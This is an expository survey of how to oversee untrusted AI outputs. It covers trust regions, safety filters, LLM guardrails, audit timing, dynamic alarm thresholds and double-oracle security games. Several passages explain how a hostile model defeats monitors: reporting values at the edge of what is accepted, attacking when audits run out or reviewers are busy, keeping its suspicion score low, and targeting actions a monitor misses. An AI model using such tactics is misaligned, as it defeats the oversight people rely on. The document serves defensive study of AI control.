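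In oversight, the potential harm is usually much larger than the potential benefit. Fudenberg and Liang show that their main results hold when payoffs are unequal, but the order of the groups changes. If a wrong decision loses ten times what a right one gains, the default switches at a base rate of 10/11, or about 91%. They omit the analysis of groups with base rates between one half and the switching point, and many of an overseer's tasks could fall in that range.

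They also assume that the AI is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and suggest studying partial alignment in later work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) partly addresses this case. It proves that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment when the AI's values differ from the user's. Handing over a particular kind of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do enough that the user cannot.

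## How far to edit an untrusted output

An overseer who edits an output instead of deferring has to decide when to edit and how much to change. The three-band example covered only when to edit, because every edit in it removed half the harm. In practice, an edit can be light or heavy. If an AI estimates a 97% chance that a server will fail this month, the overseer could act on that estimate, treat it as 80%, or ignore it.

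*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) solves this problem exactly for an adviser that reports probabilities. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability α. Otherwise it may send any report, and the decision-maker plans for the most damaging one. Dworczak and Smolin assume only that the decision-maker can't rule out any output, not that a misaligned AI would be hostile. Their model has no suspicion score, and the decision-maker can check a report only against its own information.

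### The trust region

They prove that every optimal policy is equivalent to choosing a *trust region*, a set of reports that the decision-maker takes at face value. The decision-maker replaces any report outside the region with the closest one inside it and acts on that. If the region runs from 33% to 67%, a report of 60% stays the same and a report of 97% becomes 67%.

The measure of closeness is the *Bregman distance*, which here is the payoff the decision-maker would lose by acting on the replacement if the original report were true. If the decision-maker's loss is the squared error of a forecast, this distance is the squared difference between the two probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the closest trusted report is always the nearer end of the region. With more than two possibilities, some changes in belief affect the decision much more than others, and the region can have a complicated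 shape.

Accepting a wider range of reports helps when the adviser is truthful and hurts when it is not, and near the extremes the harm outweighs the help. Raising the upper limit from 90% to 91% matters with a truthful adviser only in the few cases where its belief is above 90%. An adversary who wants to push the decision upward always reports the highest value the decision-maker will accept, so the same change makes every one of those lies more damaging.

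### A worked case

Suppose the decision-maker has to state a probability and loses the square of its error, and the adviser's true beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the trust region runs from 1 − t to t. An adversary does the most damage by pushing the decision up to t if its belief is below one half, and down to 1 − t if its belief is above one half.

The decision-maker therefore acts on t in two situations. Either a truthful adviser has a belief above t, which happens with probability α(1 − t) and gives an average belief of (1 + t)/2, or an adversary has a belief below one half, which happens with probability (1 − α)/2 and gives an average belief of 1/4. Dworczak and Smolin show that at the best limit, t equals the average belief over both situations:

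t = [α(1 − t)(1 + t)/2 + (1 − α)/8] / [α(1 − t) + (1 − α)/2].

Multiplying out gives 4αt² − 4(1 + α)t + 1 + 3α = 0, and the solution between one half and 1 is

t = [(1 + α) − √((1 − α)(1 + 2α))] / (2α).

The table compares the average loss under this policy with the loss from ignoring the adviser (always saying 50%) and from taking every report at face value.

| Chance that the adviser is truthful | Trust region | Loss, ignoring all reports | Loss, trusting all reports | Loss, with the trust region |
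|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% only | 0.250 | 0.458 | 0.250 |
| 80% | 33% to 67% | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.225 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.172 |

Even an adviser who is always truthful leaves a loss of 0.167, because its own beliefs are uncertain. When the adviser is 80% likely to be truthful, trusting every report is worse than ignoring the adviser, and using the trust region is better than either. At 99%, the decision-maker should still cut a report of 100% to 92%, though the benefit is very small.

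An overseer will rarely know α, but in this example a wrong guess increases the loss only slightly. If the overseer sets the region for an α of 99% and the true value is 90%, the loss rises from 0.203 to 0.214. Setting it for 90% when the true value is 99% raises the loss from 0.172 to 0.178.

Cutting an extreme report back also works much better than discarding it. Suppose α is 80% and the decision-maker says 50% whenever a report falls outside the range from 33% to 67%. The loss is then 0.271, which is worse than ignoring the adviser. An adversary who knows the rule sends reports exactly at the edge, so discarding extreme reports affects only truthful ones. Moving the edge does not help, because the best symmetric range is always one that includes every report or none.

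The same limits hold in Dworczak and Smolin's medical example, where a doctor decides whether to order more tests using an AI's reading of an X-ray and an independent estimate from interviewing the patient. The two possible mistakes are equally bad. A doctor who fully trusted the AI would order tests whenever the two probabilities added up to more than 100%, so if the AI reported 99%, a personal estimate of just over 1% would be enough. If the AI is truthful with probability 75%, the trust region runs from 36% to 64%. The report of 99% then counts as 64%, and the doctor orders tests only if the personal estimate is above 36%.

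If a correct decision matters more for sick patients than for healthy ones, the region moves upward, and the doctor should trust high reports more and low reports less. In general, the region shifts toward beliefs where a little more information would change the decision least.

### Why the policy is also an equilibrium

Of 1,000 reports from advisers who are truthful 80% of the time, about 261 are truthful reports above 67%, and the beliefs behind them average 84%. Another 100 are high reports from adversaries whose real beliefs average 25%. The average belief behind all 361 reports is 67%, so a decision-maker who acts on 67% after any high report is using the right probability.

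An adversary can make this true at every level of report by lying more often where truthful reports are higher. It has to send about 30 lies for every 100 truthful reports of 80%, and about 77 for every 100 truthful reports of 100%. A report of 100% then carries no more information than a report of 67%. The attacker in the classification game similarly kept the chance of harm the same at two levels of reward.

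The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. The game is zero-sum, so the decision-maker gains nothing by committing to the policy in advance. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such an equilibrium exists for yes-or-no questions and for any problem with finitely many possible beliefs and kinds of private information. By their result, a proposed policy is optimal if some way of lying does the most damage against it and also makes it the best response to every report.

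### When advice is worth having

An adviser is worthless if an adversary can lie in a way that makes the reports unrelated to the truth. On a yes-or-no question, an adversary who knows the answer can always give the wrong one. If half of advisers are adversaries, the reports are then no better than a coin toss. If more than half are honest (α > 1/2), there are too few lies to cancel out the truthful reports.

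With more possible answers, a much less trustworthy adviser can still be useful. Suppose one of ten files contains a flaw, each file is equally likely to contain it, and the adviser knows which one does. If α is 20%, the file the adviser names contains the flaw at least 20% of the time, however the adversary lies. A reviewer with time to read one file would find the flaw only 10% of the time by picking at random. The adviser becomes worthless only when α falls to 10%, because an adversary can then make the report uninformative by naming each of the nine files without the flaw equally often.

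Dworczak and Smolin prove a theorem about decision-makers for whom every piece of information is useful. With N possible states of the world, advice has value to them when α, the probability that the adviser is truthful, exceeds a threshold that always lies between 1/N and 1/2. The threshold depends on how varied the adviser's information is, but any adviser who is truthful more than half the time is worth consulting.

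### All or nothing with two actions

The result changes if the decision-maker has only two actions and no information of its own. Suppose an AI advises on whether to install each of a series of software updates. Averaged over all the updates, installing the ones that the AI privately thinks are good would gain G, and installing the ones it thinks are bad would lose L.

A decision-maker who follows the advice gains G if the adviser is truthful. An adversary will recommend exactly the bad updates, for a loss of L. The expected payoff is therefore αG − (1 − α)L. Without the advice, the decision-maker could install nothing, for a payoff of 0, or install everything, for G − L. Following the advice is better than both only if

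α > max(L, G)/(L + G).

When the gain G is 1 and the loss L is 4, the decision-maker should follow every recommendation if the adviser is truthful more than 80% of the time, and none if it is truthful less often. This threshold rises to 90% if L is 9 and falls to 50% if G and L are equal.

A partial edit has no value here because it can't lead to an intermediate action. Reports of 67% and 97% both result in installing the update, so changing one to the other has no effect. The same is true when an overseer can only release an output or defer. How much to edit matters only when a partly edited output has a value between those of the original and the fully edited version.

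### From probabilities to code

Reducing a reported probability is a model of editing, but code and prose don't have a numerical scale like probability's. An overseer can reduce 97% to 67%, but can't simply make a two-hundred-line change to a login page a third less harmful. For example, deleting one of two hidden back doors may leave the attacker with as much access as before.

Some outputs have a scale, such as the size of a refund, the number of customer records that a script may read, or how long a password stays valid. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organizations approve a range for such recommendations in advance. A recommendation outside the range would either move to the nearest permitted value or go to a slower process, such as a second reading or a person's approval. Settings in code could get the same treatment, but the rest of the code would still need an audit, a different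 kind of edit, or deferral.

### Safety filters

Control engineers have studied partial corrections for decades, because the commands that steer a machine are usually numbers. A *safety filter* sits between a machine and the program that controls it, and changes a command only if the command could lead to disaster. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe three components that these filters share:

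- a *monitor* that judges whether a proposed command is safe;
- a *fallback*, which is a way of controlling the machine that keeps it safe but may not get the job done;
- an *intervention rule* that determines what happens when the monitor flags a command.

The monitor has to anticipate failures. A drone flying toward a wall too fast to turn or stop is already unsafe, even if it hasn't hit anything yet. Engineers therefore work with the *safe set*, which contains only the states from which the machine can avoid failure from then on.

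Hsu and colleagues call a filter *least restrictive* if it changes a command only when that command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter prevents failure whatever the controlling program does, so it would work even on a hostile program. Its designers need to know what counts as failure and how the machine responds to commands, but not what the program is trying to achieve or how likely it is to be hostile. A decision-maker using a trust region lacks that kind of knowledge, because it can't tell whether the report it receives is true.

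When Hsu and colleagues wrote, calculating the largest safe set exactly was practical only for systems with up to about six continuous variables, so most filters use a smaller safe set or an approximate one.

### Override and smallest change

The two main intervention rules differ in when they act and how much they change. An *override* leaves the command alone until the machine reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the fallback. A *smallest-change* rule replaces the command with the nearest one that satisfies a safety condition. That condition usually comes from a *control barrier function*, which measures the remaining safety margin and limits how fast it may shrink.

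For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second toward a wall and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is the distance to the wall minus 40 metres. The driver wants to hold the speed steady, and the smallest-change rule lets the margin shrink each second by no more than its current size.

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Override | Smallest change |
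|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | none | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | none | none |
| 55 m | 15 m | none | brake at 1.25 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | none | brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 5 m/s² |

The smallest-change rule intervenes sooner than the override but changes the driver's commands less. The override gives the driver more freedom until it takes over completely. If the driver keeps heading for the wall, an override can also switch on and off repeatedly at the edge, which makes the car jerk. Most filters still either leave a command alone or correct it outright, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), and researchers have studied the intervention rule much less than the monitor.

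An engineer can make a smallest-change filter more cautious by reducing how fast the margin may shrink, or by moving the edge of the safe set inward. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, tried both with a simulated racing car, counting how many evenly spaced gates it passed in a fixed time. At the slower rate, the car never crashed in 100 trials and passed 120.8 gates on average. Doubling the rate raised the average to 125.5 gates, but the car crashed in 2% of trials. With the faster rate and a small buffer at the edge, the car again never crashed and passed 124.9 gates, so adding the buffer avoided crashes with less loss of speed than using the slower rate.

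In a simpler race, Wang and colleagues could compare each monitor with the true safe set. With one monitor that had a false-safe rate of 26%, the car avoided crashing in only 68% of trials. With another that had a false-unsafe rate of 37%, the car never crashed and passed more gates than with any other monitor. An overcautious monitor need not slow the work down if its corrections are small, but calling dangerous states safe led to crashes.

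Making the smallest possible change at each step can lead to more change in total. A driver who steers slightly to one side early on may avoid a hard swerve later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that estimates how much correction will be needed later and makes small changes in advance. In a simulated collision-avoidance task with 100 new starting points, it cut total correction by about half compared with a filter that only minimizes the change at each step. Similarly, an overseer who edits a long coding job step by step might avoid many later edits by changing an early design decision.

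The quality of the fallback also affects when a filter has to act. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that test whether a machine could still reach safety by switching to a backup plan. One accepts or rejects the next command, another changes it as little as possible, and the third looks for the latest moment when switching would still be safe. All three can interfere unnecessarily, because they test whether the backup plan would work, not whether the original plan would stay safe. The third filter reduces this problem. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the original command alone in every state where the accept-or-reject filter does, and possibly in others. A weak trusted model would likewise force an overseer to step in early, while that model can still repair the damage.

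### Safety filters for language models

Guardrails for language models mostly block text they classify as unsafe. *BarrierSteer* (2026) criticizes this approach for not steering the model toward a safe alternative. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of an assistant whose advice could lead someone to put the wrong bowl in a microwave. A filter should change the advice to mention a microwave-safe bowl rather than refuse to give it.

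Smallest-change rules for text need a numerical measure of safety. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a toxicity score and adjust the model's internal state as it writes, so that the text stays a set distance away from the toxic range. They tested the method on a small model. It requires access to the untrusted model's internal state, and it covers only the kind of harm that the score measures, so a toxicity score would not help with a hidden flaw in a login page.

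Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter called ReGuard that learns from what happens after an output instead of its wording. They trained a small, one-billion-parameter language model to act as both monitor and fallback. In the main test, an AI agent steered a simulated car around obstacles. It worked from only a written description of the scene and chose at each step to turn left, turn right or go straight. ReGuard learned from how close the car came to an obstacle or the edge of the road.

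They first let each fallback do all the driving:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact knowledge of the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fallback trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier and had no training for this task, so newer ones might close some of the gap. A model trained on the task using poor safety judgements did little better than GPT-5. The same method reached 81.9% with judgements from the filter with exact knowledge, so most of the difference came from the quality of the judgements.

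Pandya and colleagues then used one version of ReGuard to protect driving agents built on several language models of different sizes. It intervened only when its monitor predicted an unavoidable failure. They compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail whose only fallback after flagging an action is to stop. With ReGuard, more cars reached the goal than with any other guardrail, whichever model was driving. The LlamaGuard version had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act, whereas a real car would have kept moving. With LlamaGuard, no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail.

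Adding a good fallback to the LlamaGuard monitor barely helped. That monitor had learned to recognize actions that would cause a crash at the next step, which was often too late for the fallback to prevent it. ReGuard's monitor and fallback were trained together, so the monitor flagged danger while the fallback could still deal with it. An overseer who buys a monitor from one supplier and a trusted model from another could have the same problem.

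In a second test, an AI shopping agent had to bring a basket under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, while the smaller general-purpose models succeeded from four or five. Eight baskets are too few to rank the systems, but one failure shows why looking ahead matters. The model used up its removals on cheap items and could not get under the limit.

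In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. The share of trips that reached the goal safely rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, although ReGuard had to intervene at 62% of the steps. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which way to steer, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows when something has gone wrong, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks lack one. In driving tests, its monitor passed 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but caught only 56% of those from which the fallback could not. The driving agents were weak rather than hostile, and a hostile agent would look for the 44% of dangerous actions that the monitor misses.

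### Choosing between the responses

A refusal returns nothing when an output is too risky, so it is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is true for most code, but not for an urgent security fix. For example, if a new login page is refused, the old one keeps working. An override is closer to deferral, because a trusted process takes over, and a smallest-change rule is a form of editing.

Suppose an AI buys office supplies with a limit of $50 per order and submits an order for $80. Refusing the order leaves the office without supplies. Overriding it replaces it with a standard order from a trusted list. A smallest-change rule removes only enough items to bring the total within the limit, which keeps most of an honest model's order.

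A hostile model that knows the limit will order $50 of useless goods, and none of the three responses will stop it. Against such a model, the limit determines how much harm gets through, and the response to larger orders affects only honest work. This favours making the smallest change to those orders, for the same reason that cutting back extreme reports was better than discarding them.

The argument is weaker if the attacker doesn't know the limit or can't control its output precisely. The attacker may then ask for $80 of useless goods. A smallest-change rule would cut the order to $50, while a refusal or an override would let none of it through. A smallest-change rule also corrects only what the monitor measures, so it can cut the total to $50 without detecting that the goods are useless. An order from the trusted list would not contain them.

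## Thresholds that change over time and games too large to solve exactly

Most of the thresholds so far apply to a single output and stay the same throughout the day. When an AI agent works all day, an attacker can wait until a harmful change would do the most damage, such as during a payment system's monthly payroll run, or until reviewers are busy.

Timing matters even more when audits can run out. Suppose 100 high-scoring outputs arrive in the morning and 100 in the afternoon, and reviewers can audit 100 a day. A harmful output does 5 units of harm in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, and an audit removes 80% of that harm, as before.

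| How reviewers use the audits | Harm from a morning attack | Harm from an afternoon attack |
|---|---|---|
| in order of arrival | 1 | 10 |
| evenly over the day | 3 | 6 |
| 25 in the morning, 75 in the afternoon | 4 | 4 |

Reviewers who audit outputs in order of arrival use up their audits by noon, so an attacker who waits until the afternoon faces none. They still audit half of all outputs, the same share that a calculation ignoring time would give. Moving audits to the hours with more at stake limits the worst attack to 4.

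### Choosing when to attack

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) solves the timing problem for a detector that protects a physical system, such as a water network, against false sensor readings. The detector keeps a running score that adds up small signs of trouble and falls back toward zero while readings look normal, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An overseer could keep a similar score for an agent's actions over a long task.

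A lower threshold finds attacks sooner but raises more false alarms. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing a delay δ, the number of hours between the start of an attack and the alarm. Let T be the number of hours in the day, FP(δ) the false-alarm rate, C the cost of investigating a false alarm, and D(k) the damage that an undetected attack does in hour k. If an attack starts in hour s, the defender's loss is

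C × FP(δ) × T + D(s) + D(s + 1) + … + D(s + δ).

The first term is the loss from false alarms, and the rest is the attacker's payoff. The attacker knows the threshold and keeps attacking until the alarm, so its only decision is when to start. Its best response is to attack during the δ + 1 consecutive hours with the most total damage.

To find the best fixed threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues try every delay, find the worst starting time for each, and keep the delay with the smallest loss. The number of steps grows with the square of T, because each damage total can be computed from the previous one by adding one hour's damage and subtracting another's. A 24-hour day has at most 576 combinations of delay and starting time.

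They tested this on a simulated water network where the damage in each hour was proportional to demand. When the penalty for a false alarm was 7, the best delay was 5 hours. The worst attack started in hour 10 and did 91 units of damage, and the total loss was 171.30. When the penalty was 8, the best delay rose to 6 hours, the worst attack did 99 units of damage, and the total loss was 181.86. False alarms made up about 83 of that loss. They added to the loss all day, although the worst attack ran only from hour 9 to hour 15.

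### Thresholds that vary by the hour

A threshold that changes during the day can be strict when an attack would do the most harm and loose the rest of the time. Suppose an agent's working day has six periods, in which an undetected attack does 1, 1, 6, 6, 1 and 1 units of harm. A strict threshold catches an attack in the period when it starts, but loses 3 units per period to false alarms. A loose threshold catches it one period later, but loses only 0.5 units per period to false alarms.

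| Periods with the strict threshold | Worst period to start an attack | Harm | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 3 or 4 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| none | 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 3 or 4 | 6 | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 only | 2 or 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

One strict period removes most of the danger. An attack that starts in period 3 no longer reaches period 4, and one that starts in period 4 does most of its harm in that period before the loose threshold catches it in period 5. The overseer has to change the threshold twice, so this schedule is better than a fixed loose threshold only if each change costs less than 1.25.

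Ghafouri and colleagues find the best schedule in two stages. In the first, they set a cap on the damage from any attack and find the schedule that stays within it with the smallest combined loss from false alarms and threshold changes. This extends the static linear program's approach to thresholds that change over time. In the six-period example, a cap of 6 requires three strict periods, a cap of 7 requires one, and a cap of 12 requires none.

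They solve the first stage by *dynamic programming*, which breaks a long problem into steps and works backwards from the last one. At each hour, the algorithm needs to know only the current delay setting and how long the oldest undetected attack could have been running. For each possible new delay there are two cases:

- If the delay is longer than the oldest attack has been running, the detector catches nothing, and that attack continues for another hour.
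- Otherwise the detector catches the oldest attack. The algorithm rejects the delay if that attack has already done more damage than the cap allows.

From the remaining delays, it picks the one with the lowest total cost over this hour and all later hours, including the cost of changing the threshold.

The second stage repeats the calculation for different caps and picks the one that gives the smallest sum of damage, false alarms and threshold changes. It only needs to test caps equal to the total damage over some run of consecutive hours, and a 24-hour day has at most 300 such caps. In the worst case, the number of steps grows with the sixth power of T. That is about 190 million for a day of hourly thresholds, which a computer can handle, but more than 10¹⁷ for a month.

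On the water network, false alarms still carried a penalty of 8, and each threshold change carried a penalty of 10. The best schedule allowed a delay of 23 hours until hour 11, one hour around midday and three hours later in the day.

| | Fixed threshold | Threshold that varies by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from the worst attack | 99 | 39 |
| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

Three settings require two changes, which account for 20 of the total loss, so false alarms account for about 80. That is nearly as much as with the fixed threshold. Almost all the benefit came from shifting the same number of false alarms to more dangerous times.

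The advantage shrinks as the cost of each change rises, and it disappears at a cost of 45 or more. By these figures, making two changes is worthwhile only below a cost of about 31, and between there and 45 the defender changes the threshold only once. Changing a software setting takes almost no effort, but engineers who have to adjust to new rules several times a day may still find it disruptive.

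The total loss includes the full damage of one attack every day. An overseer who expects attacks to be rare could skip the second stage and set the cap directly, for the reasons that favoured a cap in the static case. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the detector always finds the attack after a known delay. An AI model that can keep its suspicion score low might never set off the alarm, and could then keep causing damage until the task ends.

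### Drawing a new threshold each period

Ghafouri and colleagues left randomized thresholds for later work. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) have the defender draw a threshold at random at the start of each period. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which threshold was drawn. It can wait for the best moment to attack and finish within one period, but it gains nothing if the detector catches it.

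Suppose that a strict threshold limits a hidden attack to 2 units of harm, a medium one to 4 and a loose one to 8, and that false alarms cause losses of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 units. The best fixed choice is the strict threshold, with a total loss of 5. If the threshold is instead picked at random, the formula in Umsonst and colleagues gives probabilities of 50% for strict, 25% for medium and 25% for loose. An attack that would do 4 units of harm then stays hidden half the time, and one that would do 8 stays hidden a quarter of the time, so each does 2 units of harm on average. The attacker gains no more than under the strict threshold, while the average loss from false alarms falls from 3 to 2.

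Their defender can also be unsure what the attacker wants, or whether there is one. It gives each possibility a probability and solves a linear program. Randomizing is worthwhile only if the expected harm from the largest hidden attack is at least what the defender saves in false alarms by moving from the second-loosest threshold to the loosest. In the example, that saving is 1 and the largest hidden attack does 8 units of harm. If the defender thinks there is only a 10% chance that an attacker exists, the expected harm is 0.8, so it always uses the loosest threshold, and an attacker who does exist causes all 8 units of harm.

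Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the attacker gains nothing after detection mostly favours the defender. As in the classification game, this assumption holds only if detection comes before the harm.

### State and hidden information

The defender of the water network needs to know little more than the time of day. An overseer may also need to track how many audits remain, how long the review queue is, and which of the model's earlier changes are already in the product. These facts make up the *state* of the game.

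Keeping track of the state is manageable on its own if both players can see it. With up to 100 outputs and up to 20 audits left, there are only 101 × 21 = 2,121 combinations. A computer can start from the last output and work backwards, solving a small game for each combination.

Hidden information enlarges the game much more. The overseer doesn't know which released outputs were harmful, so its best response to the next one may depend on everything it has seen. Suppose it sees a low or high score for each of five outputs and releases or defers each in turn. There are 2 possible histories at the first output, 4 at the second and 32 at the fifth, for a total of 62. A policy specifies a response to each history, so there are 2⁶² policies, or more than four billion billion. For ten outputs, the number of policies has 616 digits.

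*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes this growth as doubly exponential. It also notes that when the state is hidden, finding even one player's best response to a fixed opponent is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are at least as hard as the NP-hard scheduling problems that airport screeners face, and probably harder.

The attacker can lack information too. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, built a game on a network of AI agents, some of which an attacker can take over. The defender can audit, reset or isolate agents, but sees only noisy signals of which ones the attacker controls. The attacker can't see the resets, so it has to probe the agents to learn which ones it still controls.

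### The double oracle method

The *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, can solve a game without listing every policy. An oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one or a few policies for each player.
2. Solve the small matrix game in which the players can mix only those policies.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, searching all possible policies.
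4. Add any best response that improves on the current mix and go back to step 2. Stop when neither player can improve.

Suppose an overseer can audit one of five systems each day, and an audit stops any attack on that system. An attack that gets through does 10 units of harm to payments, 8 to login, 3 to reports, 2 to help pages and 1 to logos. In the small game, both players can at first choose only reports.

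| Round | Overseer can audit | Attacker can attack | Harm in the small game | Best response to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reports | reports | 0 | attack payments |
| 2 | reports | reports, payments | 10 | audit payments |
| 3 | reports, payments | reports, payments | 2.3 | attack login |
| 4 | reports, payments | reports, payments, login | 8 | audit login |
| 5 | reports, payments, login | reports, payments, login | 4.4 | none |

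In round 3, the overseer audits the payments system 77% of the time and the reports system 23%, which limits the average harm from attacking either to 2.3 units. It never audits login, so the attacker's best response is to attack login, which does 8 units of harm. By round 5, the overseer audits payments with probability 5/9 and login with probability 4/9. Attacking either one does 4.4 units of harm on average, and the other three systems are not worth attacking. The small game never includes help pages or logos.

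The best responses also show how close the method is to finishing. In round 3, the attacker's best response does 8 units of harm and the overseer's best response to the attacker's mix allows 2.3, so the harm in the full game's solution must lie between 2.3 and 8.

With a finite number of policies, the method always stops, because every round adds at least one new policy. Zhang and Sandholm report that it usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games with too many states to list. But they also construct games in which the number of rounds grows exponentially. In one, both players pick a number and the higher number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. The best response to any mix of the numbers played so far is at most one above the highest of them, so the highest number rises by at most one each round. If ten yes-or-no choices determine each number,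 the method takes about a thousand rounds, and with thirty choices it takes about a billion.

### Learning a best response

In large games, step 3 is too hard to solve exactly. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a reward, can find an approximate best response by having the program play repeatedly against the opponent's current mix. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a family of methods that extend the double oracle in this way.

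Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, used this approach to decide which security alerts people should investigate. Companies' detection systems raise far more alerts than anyone can read. In each half-hour period of their game, normal activity sets off false alerts, and the attacker chooses attacks, which set off alerts too. The defender then decides how many alerts of each type to investigate. Investigating any one of an attack's alerts exposes the attack.

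The attacker sees the full state and knows the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender will investigate this time. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type. Assuming the attacker knows this much is cautious, since in a zero-sum game a less informed attacker can only do worse.

Some attacks are much easier to find than others. In the data, a password-guessing attack set off 1,230 alerts, among about 7,200 false ones of the same type, so ten random checks of that type would find the attack about 79% of the time. An attack on a website set off only 6 alerts among about 1,600, so ten checks would find it about 4% of the time.

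Tong and colleagues trained two neural networks for each player, one to choose actions and one to estimate how well they would turn out. The defender's action network divides the investigation budget among alert types, and the attacker's gives a probability for each attack. In each round, the team added the trained policies to a small game, solved it by linear programming and trained again. The process isn't guaranteed to stop, because there are infinitely many possible policies, but in their experiments it stopped in fewer than 15 rounds.

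The first test used recorded network traffic and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. There were about 92,000 false alerts per period, and the defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500. The learned policy did 50% better, measured by the defender's loss, than dividing investigations evenly among alert types. Following Suricata's own priorities did worst, because an attacker who knows a fixed order can choose attacks whose alerts the defender rarely investigates. Misjudging the attacker's budget increased the learned policy's loss by only about 5%.

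In the second test, on credit card fraud, the learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives. These included two earlier game-theoretic methods that optimize for one period at a time. Both methods model a strategic attacker, but not one who can adapt from one period to the next, and both sometimes did worse than dividing the budget evenly.

Against a simpler attacker that always chose the most damaging attacks within its budget, one of those earlier methods, RIO, beat the learned policy by 8% with a small defence budget and 13% with a large one. Preparing for the worst attacker therefore gives worse results when the real one is less capable. But with the large defence budget, a more careful attacker could increase RIO's loss by nearly 18%.

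### Better learners and larger games

Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022), in *SAC-AP*, kept the same game but replaced the learning algorithm with one that rewards a policy for staying varied, so that it explores more. The defender's loss fell further in both tests when the attacker had its usual budget:

| Test | Small defence budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 20.8% lower | 17.1% lower | 4.5% lower |
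| Card fraud | 20.5% lower | 14.6% lower | 7.2% lower |

The largest reduction, 30%, came when the defender had overestimated the attacker's budget. If these reductions are real, the earlier defender was not close to a best response. But Chavali and colleagues also trained attackers with the new algorithm, and they don't say whether every defence faced the same attacker, so weaker attacks could explain some of the difference.

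Some more recent work on alerts does not include an attacker who adapts. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, trained a policy on stored alerts while limiting unnecessary escalations. On their measure of unnecessary escalations, the policy scored 0.000, compared with 0.007 and 0.041 for two methods that look for unusual alerts. The three methods prioritized largely different groups of alerts, so an overseer might benefit from combining them, since an output designed to get past one could still be flagged by another.

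Computer networks add a further difficulty, because a player can act on any subset of the machines. Twenty machines already have more than a million subsets, so efficient learning depends on narrowing the choice. *CyGym* (2025) searches for good combinations by improving one part of an action at a time. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, train a second program to pick the few machines that matter most, and let the player act only on those. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines, this doubled the average payoff per machine from 0.07 to 0.14. It also gave the highest payoff with 10,000 machines, though the comparisons used only two runs of each method.

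Ignoring most of the machines can exclude the best action. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove that if this loses at most Δ at any step, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. They used a γ of 0.99, so the losses could add up to 100Δ. The proof assumes the player otherwise chooses perfectly, which a trained program does not. They also reuse stored estimates to save time, but do not prove a limit on the error this causes.

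### When the learned attacker misses the best attack

Ghafouri and colleagues check every starting time, so they always find the worst attack in their model. Training an attacker instead may miss it. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) describes the usual training as needing a great deal of data and having no guarantee of finding a high-quality best response, especially in complex tasks.

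If the overseer's learner does badly, the overseer gets a worse policy than it could have had, but a good attacker will still show how much harm that policy allows. The overseer will underestimate that harm, however, if the attacker's learner does badly.

In the example with five systems, suppose the attacker's learner fails to discover the attack on login in round 3. Neither player can then find an improvement, so the method stops. The overseer keeps auditing only payments and reports, and believes the worst attack does 2.3 units of harm when it does 8. The correct policy from round 5 allows 4.4. An overseer who compared the reported figures of 2.3 and 4.4 would choose the first policy, which allows nearly twice as much harm as the second.

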